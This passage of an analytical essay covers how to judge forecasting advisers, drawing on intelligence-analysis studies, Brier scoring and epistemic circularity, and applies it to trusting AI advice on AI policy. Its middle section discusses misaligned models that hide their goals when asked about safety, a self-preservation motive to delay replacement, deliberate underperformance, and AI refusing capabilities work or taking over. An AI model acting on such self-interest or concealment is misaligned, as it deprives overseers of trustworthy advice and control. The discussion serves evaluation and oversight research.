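The analysts' calibration error was mainly underconfidence. They could tell what would happen better than their probabilities suggested. They were most underconfident on the harder questions and on the ones that mattered more to policymakers. Laboratory studies usually find that people are overconfident about hard questions. Mandel and Barnes attribute the difference to accountability, since the analysts had to defend every judgment to managers and sceptical officials.

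This kind of error is easy to correct after the event. Mandel and Barnes replaced each stated probability $f$ with

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

which is the same as raising the odds to the power $a$. If $a$ is greater than 1, the forecasts become more extreme. They tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 fitted best. A forecast of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and $3^{2.2}$ is about 11.2, so the corrected odds are 11.2 to 1 and the corrected probability is about 0.92. In the same way 0.6 becomes 0.71 and 0.25 becomes 0.08, while 0.5 stays where it is. The average calibration error, which Mandel and Barnes calculate as the square root of $C$, fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. A simpler version, which rounded each result to the nearest value on the division's own scale, did nearly as well at 4.6%.

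Recalibration improved the overall score much less. With $C$ down to 0.0018 and the other two terms unchanged, the Brier score would be about 0.060 instead of 0.074. The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination, which should matter more than calibration to a client choosing between AI advisers.

The correction has its own risks. Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts they then used to measure the improvement. With one adjustable number and 1,514 forecasts, this probably exaggerates the benefit only slightly, but new analysts, or a new version of an AI model, might err by a different amount or in the other direction. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Readers may also have learned to make the adjustment themselves. If an agency corrects a forecast of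 75% to 92%, and a minister who knows the analysts are cautious applies the same correction again, the minister ends up at 99.5%.

### Short horizons and easy questions

The Canadian result surprised people who knew the earlier research, including Tetlock. In *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published with the study, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the result but doubted that it could be compared with Tetlock's own. His experts had often predicted five or more years ahead, anonymously, and many of them held strong theories. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59% covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. This difference in time horizon matters a great deal for advice about AI, because a year is long enough to learn whether companies are obeying a waiting period but probably too short to learn whether the wait made anyone safer.

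Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts had scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts had given a probability within 0.1 of the truth. Experts had rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain things looked. It is also unclear what "harder" was being compared with. Suppose the question is whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date, and they don't. A rater may call it easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

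Mandel and Barnes (2017) returned to the second objection in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using 3,622 forecasts that expressed probabilities in words. They reasoned that if easy questions explained the good results, the analysts should have done worse on the "key judgments" that reports highlight for their readers, and their near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best. Instead, the analysts did just as well on the key judgments, and their near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than the others. This is decent evidence against the objection, but near certainty is an odd test of ease for analysts who are known to be underconfident, because they may have given many easy questions a cautious 75%, which would put those questions in the less certain group. A better test would give the same questions to other forecasters and see whether they did as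 well.

The larger sample also had more forecasts that could not be scored. Mandel and Barnes could turn only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers because the language of the other 1,609 was too imprecise. Even when Mandel and Barnes counted all of those as forecasts of 50%, the analysts comfortably beat various guessing strategies. But forecasts too vague to score give a client little information.

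After ten years of this research, Mandel and Irwin (2021) concluded in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that the forecasts remained highly accurate and underconfident, whether or not analysts attached numbers to them. They also found that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves. So the 2014 scores measure the accuracy of the numbers the division kept in its files, and the officials who read the reports probably got less accurate forecasts.

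Advice that expresses a probability in words rather than numbers can be misunderstood. Friedman and colleagues (2018) recall in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general who wrote their report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. In 1977 the general was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

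Tetlock and Mellers also objected that the Brier score treats false alarms and missed events as equally bad, a problem that applies to their own research too. Analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III "should not expect public acclaim". But this is also a reason to keep score, because agencies come under pressure to warn more often after a disaster they failed to predict, and less often after a false alarm. Suppose that an adviser catches 6 of 10 real crises with 5 false alarms, and after some criticism catches 8 with 25 false alarms. It looks more vigilant, but it may only have lowered the probability at which it sounds the alarm. A client who remembers only the last mistake can't tell that from better judgment, but a client with a scored record of the adviser's probabilities can.

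### Training, teamwork and selection

The Canadian study measured how good some forecasters were, but researchers needed experiments to find out what made them good. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast the same world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate on which topics. Reputation and style of argument don't affect the score, and an AI system can enter on the same terms as a human expert.

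Tetlock's group won the tournament and built experiments into its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013. Thousands of volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts at any time.

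The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates when available, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. Another, offered only in the first year, taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. For the second year, the researchers put the 60 most accurate forecasters from the first, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them "superforecasters".

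Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. The table halves their second-year averages to put yes-or-no questions on the scale used for the Canadian analysts. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
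| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25 on a yes-or-no question, and lower scores are better, so untrained people working alone did not do much better than that in the first week. In the middle two weeks, training reduced their score by about 8%, teamwork by 18% and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' score was about half that of the untrained individuals. Everyone did better in the last week because much of the answer was in the news by then.

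These results support Mandel and Tetlock's argument, though awkwardly. The cheap, simple training worked, and scenario training worked slightly less well. RAND's reviewers also found scenarios more often than any other structured technique in finished intelligence reports. So at least one technique related to the approved methods passed a scored test, but nobody could have known which one would pass before the tournament.

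If the superforecasters had merely been lucky one year, they would have fallen back towards the average the next. Barbara Mellers and colleagues report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) that they didn't, two years running. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts from the tournament's first two years, found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time and was correlated with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. This consistency supports relying on a record, because a record is useful only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy.

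But all 60 superforecasters went into elite teams, so nobody can say how they would have done alone. They also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 and answering 95 questions each against 61. Some of their advantage must come from keeping up with the news. An AI system could update every forecast every day, and a high score earned this way would be useful to a ministry that wanted to monitor a situation. It would be weaker evidence of how the system would do on a decision that the ministry has to make once, early and with little information. The first-week column in the table is the most informative for that purpose.

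Volunteers in the tournament tended to be overconfident. Early on, when they said something was 100% certain, they were right only about 70% of the time. The Canadian correction would have made many of their other forecasts worse, and the warning against overconfidence that they needed would have been bad advice for the Canadians. Even so, Tetlock and Mellers report that their best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar time spans. The two groups were answering different questions, so the similarity is only suggestive.

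A forecasting score can miss what a client wants to know, as one question from the first year shows. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The organisers counted this as a yes, and trained teams scored even worse on the question than untrained individuals. Such accidents mostly cancel out over 199 questions. But a client who asked about this sea presumably wanted to know the risk of war, whereas a fishing dispute decided the question that the organisers could score.

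### Did a prediction market beat the reports?

In 2013 a Washington Post columnist reported that the tournament's best methods had produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence community. The tournament cost about $5 million a year, and the intelligence community's budget was well over a thousand times larger. Tetlock and Mellers repeated the columnist's claim but qualified it with "reportedly". Outsiders could examine a later comparison from inside the agencies. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested intelligence reports against a prediction market that the agencies ran for their own staff. Participants traded shares in possible events, using points instead of money, and a share's price served as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

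Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them as questions on the prediction market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probability each report implied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market was on average 0.302 away from the outcome, and the reports were 0.416 away. The market had more recent information, because the questions went up at least 13 days, and sometimes many months, after the reports came out. But its advantage was smallest where the delay was longest, and it persisted when the analysts updated their estimates to reflect current events.

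Although Mandel favoured prediction markets, his *Too soon to tell* (2019) disputes this apparently clear win for scored crowds over unscored experts. He scored the five readers' own forecasts, made before and after they read each report, and found something that the original paper had not mentioned.

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading | 0.194 |
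| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same estimate, updated for current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view, after reading | 0.150 |

Five readers working alone did about as well as the market, so the result gave no reason to credit the wisdom of crowds. The readers were also less accurate when they estimated a report's forecast than when they gave their own. Mandel thought the task was at fault, because it is difficult to get a precise probability out of a long document and the readers may have reused the forecasts they had just made themselves. Their own forecasts and their estimates of the reports' forecasts correlated at 0.52. If Mandel is right, Stastny and Lehner compared the market with five readers instead of with the reports.

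The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Two sets of forecasts of the same events will usually resemble each other, just as two people's guesses at next year's monthly temperatures would, because both expect a warm July. Stastny and Lehner's own check found that readers' opinions had only a small effect on their interpretations. Judging a report by how readers interpret it is also reasonable, since a minister has to read it too, but readers often interpreted the same page very differently. At least two readers answered each of 83 questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. The study therefore gives good evidence that the reports conveyed probabilities badly, but little evidence about whether the market's participants knew more than the reports' authors.

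The market was also less impressive than the comparison suggests. According to the study's calibration figures, only 18 of the 99 events happened. Giving every event an 18% chance would have produced an average error of about 0.298, slightly better than the market's 0.302. Nobody knew that rate in advance, and average error is a poor measure, because saying 0% every time would have lowered it to 0.18. Still, a forecaster can beat a weak rival without being good. An AI adviser could outscore a ministry's written reports and still do worse than a simple rule, and the ministry would find out only by including such a rule in the comparison.

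For a fairer trial, Mandel suggests giving the same questions to a prediction market and to analysts working in their usual way, with some analysts using approved verbal terms and others using numbers. Even then, the winner might succeed for reasons other than its method, because traders choose their own questions and get regular feedback, while analysts usually have to take the questions officials give them.

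### Advice that is useful without being a forecast

Defenders of written analysis can point out that ministers read briefings for explanations as well as probabilities, such as who has power in another country or why a company would want to evade a rule. A quarter of the Canadian judgments were explanations of this kind, and Mandel and Barnes had no way to score them.

Stastny and Lehner's data suggest an indirect way to test whether a report improves its readers' understanding. If it does, their own forecasts should become more accurate after they read it, whatever the report predicts. Readers sometimes moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from the report's. One started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. Of 37 such moves, 32 made the reader's forecast more accurate. Stastny and Lehner conclude that the readers had learned something from the analysis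 that the analysts had missed.

That may be right, but so few of the events happened that any reader who became more sceptical would usually have forecast more accurately. It is also unclear whether reading the reports helped overall. The readers' forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although their average Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.150. A control group who read something else, or thought about the question for longer, would have helped show whether the reports themselves made a difference.

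A ministry could run this test on an AI adviser with such a group included. Officials would write down their own probabilities, read either the adviser's briefing or an ordinary one, and then forecast again. Their scores would show whether the adviser's explanations had improved their forecasts, even if the adviser had made none of its own. The scores still wouldn't cover conditional forecasts, which Mandel and Barnes left out, and a decision about a waiting period depends mostly on those. If the government imposes the wait, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened without it.

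## The view that advice about AI is a special case

Suppose an AI adviser has passed both kinds of test. Its briefings have held up under inspection, and for two years it has forecast elections, sanctions and border clashes well. A ministry now asks it whether AI companies need a 75-day waiting period, and it says they don't. Some people think the ministry has learned very little from that answer, because the adviser is an AI system, its developer has a stake in the answer, and the ministry's decision will affect how AI develops. They want separate proof before anyone relies on AI advice about AI.

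Four arguments support this view. They concern circular evidence, faults that distort an adviser's diagnosis of those same faults, conflicts of interest, and advice that changes the outcomes it predicts. People often treat them as one argument, but they differ in strength and require different evidence.

### Asking a source about itself

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Both an honest man and a liar would say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses Reid's example to introduce epistemic circularity, the use of a source's own output as evidence that the source is reliable.

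Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one wrongly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander whether he is a knight. Knights and knaves both say yes, and fools say yes half the time. If the island has equal numbers of each, a yes raises the chance that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, but it raises the chance that he is a knave equally. The visitor would do better to ask questions like whether two and two make four. A knave would get the first one wrong, and a fool would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting ten right.

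Circular reasoning is harder to spot when it takes the form of a track record. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is accurate, although she has no evidence that it is. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After many days, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and is therefore reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A ministry would be doing the same if it asked a model 200 questions about AI risk, had the same model mark the answers, and reported the result as an accuracy score.

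In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986), who gave the problem its name, asks whether people can avoid such circles at all, using the senses as his example. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the window, a friend can check by looking or by examining a photograph, but both checks rely on eyesight. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability needs premises from that same source. He concludes that a circular argument can still justify trust in a basic source such as the senses, provided that the source can justify beliefs before anyone has shown it to be reliable. But such an argument can't rationally persuade someone who seriously doubts the source, and a ministry investigating an adviser presumably has doubts.

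Stewart Cohen objected that theories like Alston's make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable. These theories reject the principle that a source can give people knowledge only if they know it is reliable. A stricter version of the principle says they must know this beforehand. If that applied to every source, nobody could know anything, because every check would need an earlier check. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to solve this problem, but a ministry doesn't have to solve it to assess an AI adviser. The adviser isn't a basic source in Alston's sense, because officials can check it without relying on it, by comparing its forecasts with events and its citations with the documents. They can therefore apply the stricter rule to the adviser without applying it to their own eyesight.

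The circularity argument also supports the special-case view less than one might expect. Barnett argues that trusting a doubtful source is a mistake on any subject, so asking it about itself raises no special problem. If he is right, a ministry without independent grounds for trusting an adviser shouldn't accept its advice about AI or its forecast of wheat prices. A ministry with such grounds still needs to know whether they extend to advice about AI, and the circularity argument alone can't settle that.

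### Which checks are independent

An investigation can't support a conclusion if it could not have counted against it. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* illustrates this rule with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is correct and with convincing inventions if it isn't. The jester's stories happen to be true, but the king learns nothing from them, because he would have heard much the same if the rumour were false. A developer that trains a model to describe itself as safe likewise learns nothing by asking the model whether it is safe.

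Roxanne could avoid this problem by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum says philosophers have written very little about what makes such a check independent. He tentatively suggests that it depends partly on whether the investigator could notice a bad result.

Some checks on AI systems look independent but aren't. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a software agent that queries a second language model about whether to do something and treats its approval as an observation. In the code, this looks like contact with the outside world, but nobody has observed anything. A ministry that uses one chatbot to review another's briefing risks the same mistake. The second chatbot may well find a gap in the argument, but its approval adds no new facts about whether a waiting period would work.

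Consistency checks have a related weakness. Someone whose eyesight was randomly faulty would notice many contradictions, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone whose eyesight was systematically faulty might go on trusting it. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that methods in which a language model checks its own answers can't detect errors it makes consistently. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that self-criticism makes a model more reliable only when combined with outside verification, such as an experiment, human feedback or a formal proof.

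A source's own words can still be evidence about its reliability. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, it is dogmatic to trust a witness merely because the witness claims to be reliable, but it can be legitimate to judge a witness by critically examining a rich body of testimony. Officials could ask an adviser about the waiting period in fifty different ways and look for contradictions. Because the adviser could fail this test, passing it is some evidence against carelessness, but not against a steady bias.

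### A fault that distorts its own diagnosis

The argument from shared failure is more specific to AI. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers meant to give it. The case for a waiting period depends in large part on whether developers can reliably prevent misalignment. If the adviser is itself misaligned, that may affect what it says on this question.

Suppose that officials think there is a 20% chance that the adviser is misaligned. They ask it whether it is safe, and it says "safe". If $a$ is the probability that an aligned model would say this, and $m$ is the probability that a misaligned one would, then the chance of misalignment after the answer is

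$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{"safe"}) = \frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m + 0.8\,a}$$

Here are three invented cases, along with what officials should conclude if the model says "unsafe" instead:

| Aligned model says "safe" | Misaligned model says "safe" | Chance of misalignment after "safe" | Chance of misalignment after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 60% | 14% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 22% | 2% |

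In the first case the answer is useless, like the jester's stories. In the second, a misaligned model sometimes reveals that it is misaligned, so "safe" is mildly reassuring and "unsafe" is alarming. In the third, a misaligned model hides its goals and an aligned one is modest about its own safety, so "safe" is slightly worrying and an admission of possible faults is a good sign. Officials who don't know which case they are in can't tell how to interpret either answer.

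Asking the model again doesn't solve the problem. In the second case, an official who treated ten "safe" answers as ten independent pieces of evidence would lower their estimate of the chance of misalignment to about 0.25%. But if the model's training determines its answers on this subject, the tenth answer was predictable from the first, and the estimate should still be about 14%.

The same arithmetic shows why a good record on other subjects may not help. If a misaligned model would forecast elections as well as an aligned one, two years of excellent election forecasts would not change the 20%. Goldhaber, in *The Levels of Trust*, imagines an adviser that is truthful 99% of the time and biased in the 1% of cases that matter, like a scheming vizier. A test of 100 questions drawn at random from everything people ask this adviser would have a 37% chance of including none of the biased cases.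 If the test did include one, the error would probably look like an ordinary mistake. A test with questions only about elections and border clashes might have no chance of finding the bias.

How much this argument should worry a ministry depends on two uncertain numbers. One is the initial 20%, which has to come from evidence other than the adviser's word. The other is how much misalignment changes what a model says about AI, since some faults might affect only how it treats customers or writes code. To estimate this, researchers could give models known faults and question them about AI, although a deliberate fault may behave differently from an accidental one.

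The argument applies to mistakes as well as deceit. In a discussion of whether AI systems should help build their successors, a commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that training may favour systems that believe whatever is convenient for their research, for example, that current alignment methods will probably work on the next model. Tests for lying would miss this error because the system would be sincere, and only evidence about the alignment methods themselves would expose it.

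### Who gains from the answer

A mandatory wait would cost AI companies money whether or not their models are misaligned. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber expects developers to have an incentive to train away any concerns that their models express about AI development. Even if nobody orders this, warnings about AI will become rarer if the staff who rate a model's answers keep marking them as alarmist. Goldhaber also expects outside pressure. If many voters came to rely on an AI system for political advice, governments would have a reason to try to influence the company that ran it.

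A conflict of interest doesn't reveal the direction of the bias, however. A company with a lead might profit from a rule that slows its rivals, and one that sells safety tools might profit from alarm. The model may have interests of its own too. David Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that so-called self-improvement usually means building a replacement. The company then discards the old model. A model that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to recommend a long wait, while its developer would probably prefer a short one. If the adviser recommends a 30-day wait, an unbiased answer might have been 75 days or 14.

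A company's interest is easy to see because it sells AI. It is much less clear whether a model has anything like an interest in its own survival, and whether that affects its policy advice. Manheim thinks theory and experiments both point to self-preservation in current systems, but he allows that a model might care more about progress, or regard its successors as good representatives of its values. In either case, it might favour a short wait after all.

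Advice from an interested party can still be useful when the client knows whose side the adviser is on. Goldhaber gives the example of a lawyer, whom people trust to make the best case for a client but not to be neutral. A ministry could similarly ask a company's model for the strongest case against the waiting period and ask someone else for the reply. It would be riskier to adopt the model's recommendation as a default without knowing how biased the model was.

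Advice against an adviser's own interest usually deserves extra weight. If a company's model recommends a rule that would cost the company a lot, commercial bias is a poor explanation. But the advice might still reflect the model's interest in delaying its replacement, or the company's interest in appearing responsible, so officials can't treat it as proof that the model is independent.

### Advice that changes what it predicts

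Advice about AI may change what companies and governments do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the probability of the event, $p$, stays the same whatever probability $q$ the forecaster announces. That assumption fails if people act on the forecast in ways that change $p$.

Suppose a serious AI accident within five years is 80% likely without a waiting period and 10% likely with one. The government will impose the waiting period if its adviser announces an accident probability of 50% or more.

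| Announced chance of an accident | Government's response | Resulting chance of an accident | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Imposes the wait | 10% | 0.58 |
| 50% | Imposes the wait | 10% | 0.25 |
| 10% | Does nothing | 80% | 0.65 |

No single number can be right in this case, because the forecast changes what the government does. If the adviser forecasts an 80% chance, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%, but if it forecasts 10%, the government does nothing and the chance is 80%. The adviser gets its best score by forecasting 50%, which matches neither outcome. The 80% warning scores very badly, even though it correctly described the danger if the government did nothing and led the government to avert most of it.

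Advice can also be self-fulfilling. If several governments consult the same adviser, it might tell each of them that the others are 90% likely to race ahead whatever happens. Each government then races because it expects the others to, and the adviser earns an excellent score of 0.01. Perhaps the governments could have reached an agreement, but the score would not show this. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that advisers could help the public coordinate, which depends on the same mechanism, with people cooperating because they expect others to.

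Conditional forecasts remove part of the difficulty. A forecast of "an 80% chance without the wait and 10% with it" remains correct whichever option the government chooses, so the adviser has no reason to adjust it to fit the decision it expects. However, the half of the forecast about the option the government rejects will still go unscored.

Human advisers face this problem too, since a warning about an attack may prevent it. The feedback argument therefore applies to any influential advice, and AI advice becomes a special case when very many people follow the same system. The argument also explains why good forecasting scores on foreign affairs may not carry over to questions about AI. The Canadian analysts mostly forecast events in the Middle East and Africa that officials in Ottawa could probably do little to change. A ministry that sets the rules for AI companies has much more power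 over the events it asks about.

A company that dislikes its model's advice can also retrain the model, and clients will then see only the version that gives a more acceptable answer. Manheim concedes that if a model refused to help build its successor, AI companies could keep trying until they succeeded, or punish the refusal. To detect such retraining, a client would need to know what earlier versions had said, including versions the company never released.

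### Why a capable AI might advise against a race

Despite these reasons for doubt, some people expect AI systems to be unusually good at recognising the danger of an AI race. Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, argues that sufficiently competent systems might realise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous, because they aren't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to manage it. They could then persuade people to pause AI development, or help them do it. Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, had previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy, but he suspects that strategy may be easier to teach. Both subjects offer little feedback from reality, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy looks like, and developers can build on smaller strategic tasks that are easier to train.

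Manheim's argument depends more on the AI's own interests. A model that helps build its successor helps end its own use, and nobody can promise that the successor will share its goals. He concludes that AI systems should refuse all research on making AI more capable, except where safety clearly dominates. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, develops a similar idea by distinguishing three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the risk from misaligned AI, and aligning the improved version. An AI that can improve itself but can't see the risk might go ahead recklessly. One that sees the risk but can't solve alignment has a reason to hold back, and one that can solve it may proceed safely. Salib thinks these abilities are much more likely to develop in a safer order than in a dangerous one.

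One commenter on Manheim's essay objects that AI systems would face the same trap as people, since each might reason that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead. Another replies that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AI systems would be less unsure. A third suggests that an AI might find ways to improve itself that preserve its character, for example by designing its own lessons, and so have little reason to refuse. A commenter on Wei Dai's post observes that many people already understand the danger but lack the power to coordinate the world, and fears that in most cases AI systems would succeed in refusing only by taking over.

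The biggest difficulty for a client is that a trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one might both advise slowing down. In the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a participant describes a tabletop exercise, in which people play out an imagined AI crisis. The participant reports that the players in the role of misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another exercise, the AI was aligned but deliberately underperformed, and the human side took this as a sign of misalignment. Because people played the AIs, these exercises aren't evidence of what AI systems will do, but they show that a cautious recommendation is consistent with more than one set of goals.

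A misaligned AI's advice to delay building a more powerful successor might still be good. If neither people nor the AI can control the successor, both benefit from delay, even if their other goals differ. But they may use the delay differently. A government would test safeguards, while a misaligned adviser might work out how to make the next model loyal to itself. Officials could therefore have reason to accept its warning about the race and still reject its advice on who should supervise the next model. Wei Dai accepts that if near-human-level AI systems are misaligned, making them better strategists could help them take over. His proposal is for people who are already fairly confident that those systems are aligned, so it can't justify that confidence.

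Some advice needs less trust because the recipient can check the reasons for it. Another commenter on Dai's post imagines a future chatbot that recommends slowing down because the people with the most relevant expertise disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track. A minister could check whether the experts disagree, and decide whether that justifies delay, without knowing anything about the chatbot's goals. The minister would then be relying on their own judgment and using the chatbot as a source of ideas.

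### Human advisers have stakes too

A ministry that distrusts AI advice will probably turn to human experts, many of whom also stand to gain or lose from the answer. Amodei's proposed rule, for example, would bind the company he runs. Other experts own shares in AI companies, depend on grants to study AI risk, or have spent years publicly defending a prediction. A useful evaluation would therefore measure the bias of both the AI adviser and the people the ministry would otherwise ask, and compare the two.

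Human experts have one possible advantage, which is that their biases may partly cancel out. Suppose that each expert's estimate of the risk from skipping the wait is off by a typical 20 percentage points because of personal stakes, with some too high and others too low. If these errors are unrelated, the average of ten experts will typically be off by only about 6 points. Ten copies of the same AI model share one bias, so their average will still be off by 20. Ten models from different companies should fall somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the typical error of the average would be about 15 points:

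$$20 \times \sqrt{0.5 + \frac{1 - 0.5}{10}} \approx 15$$

Human experts who work for the same few companies and read the same papers may also make correlated errors. A ministry choosing a panel would need to know how much its members' errors overlap. A panel of ten people from one AI company might be no better than that company's chatbot.

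## Do methods that look rigorous improve judgment?

Anyone who judges an adviser by its method assumes that careful methods lead to better answers. Researchers can test this assumption for structured techniques by teaching a technique to half of a group of analysts, giving everyone the same problem, and comparing the accuracy of the two halves. Yet nearly twenty years after Heuer published his book, research on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) still consisted of a few small studies, and hardly any had measured accuracy.

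### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A team including Mandel ran such a test with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH before the experiment and had to follow the method's eight steps. The other half, who took the course afterwards, were told only to consider how likely each hypothesis was, say which evidence was most useful, and explain why they had rejected the alternatives.

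In the problem, the analysts had to give the probability that a man from an imaginary region belonged to each of its four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members who fitted each of twelve descriptions, such as having a job or speaking a certain language. They also knew which descriptions fitted the man. All this information was accurate, so Bayes' rule gives a correct answer if one treats the descriptions as independent within each tribe.

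| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing the last column by the middle one shows how much the evidence changed each tribe's probability. The evidence made Acanda and Conda each about one and a half times as likely as their population shares alone would suggest, so Conda is far ahead of Acanda only because it is a much bigger tribe. ACH has no step for population shares, and an analyst who ignored them would have had trouble judging which of these two tribes was more likely.

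The table below compares the two groups. "Average error" is the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Analysts who used the population shares | 12% | 52% |
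| Analysts who picked the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

The difference in average error could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from ACH lowering the error by 0.02 to ACH raising it by 0.11, so they don't show that ACH does harm, but they make a large benefit on this task unlikely. ACH also didn't help people rank the hypotheses, which defenders might say it is meant to do instead of producing exact probabilities. Both groups' rankings were only weakly related to the correct one.

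The totals in the second row should have been 1, because the man belongs to exactly one tribe. When the same analysts judged only whether his tribe was friendly or hostile, their two probabilities added up to about 1. People tend to give a set of possibilities a higher total probability when they judge each one separately, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. An adviser who lists eight ways a waiting period could fail may make failure seem more likely than one who asks only whether it will fail.

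Both groups in the experiment did so badly that the benefit of a good technique might have been hard to detect. After each analyst's probabilities were scaled to add up to 1, the average error was 0.13, compared with the 0.16 expected if each analyst's four numbers had been shuffled among the tribes at random.

### Better ratings without better answers

The analysts who used ACH were far better at recognising which evidence was useful. This is roughly what Heuer hoped for, and it would have impressed anyone inspecting their work. But within the ACH group, those who rated the evidence better were hardly more accurate (a correlation of −0.10 with error). In the other group, better ratings did go with smaller errors (−0.42). The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern and called for a replication.

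*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' notes from the same experiment, which suggest where they lost insight. Only 5 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which is more sensible but isn't ACH. Only one applied the rating scale consistently. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their revised matrix, whereas in the other group every conclusion that Dhami and colleagues could check matched the analyst's earlier working.

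This casts doubt on the audit trail that Heuer promised. He did tell analysts to overrule the matrix when their judgment differed from it, and some of the nine may have been right to do so. But a colleague who disagreed with one of their conclusions would not have found the source of the disagreement in the matrix.

The rating scale can also produce disagreement among analysts who agree about the evidence. Suppose three analysts all think five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count somewhat more heavily against hypothesis B. They differ only in how strong evidence must be before they rate it −2 instead of −1.

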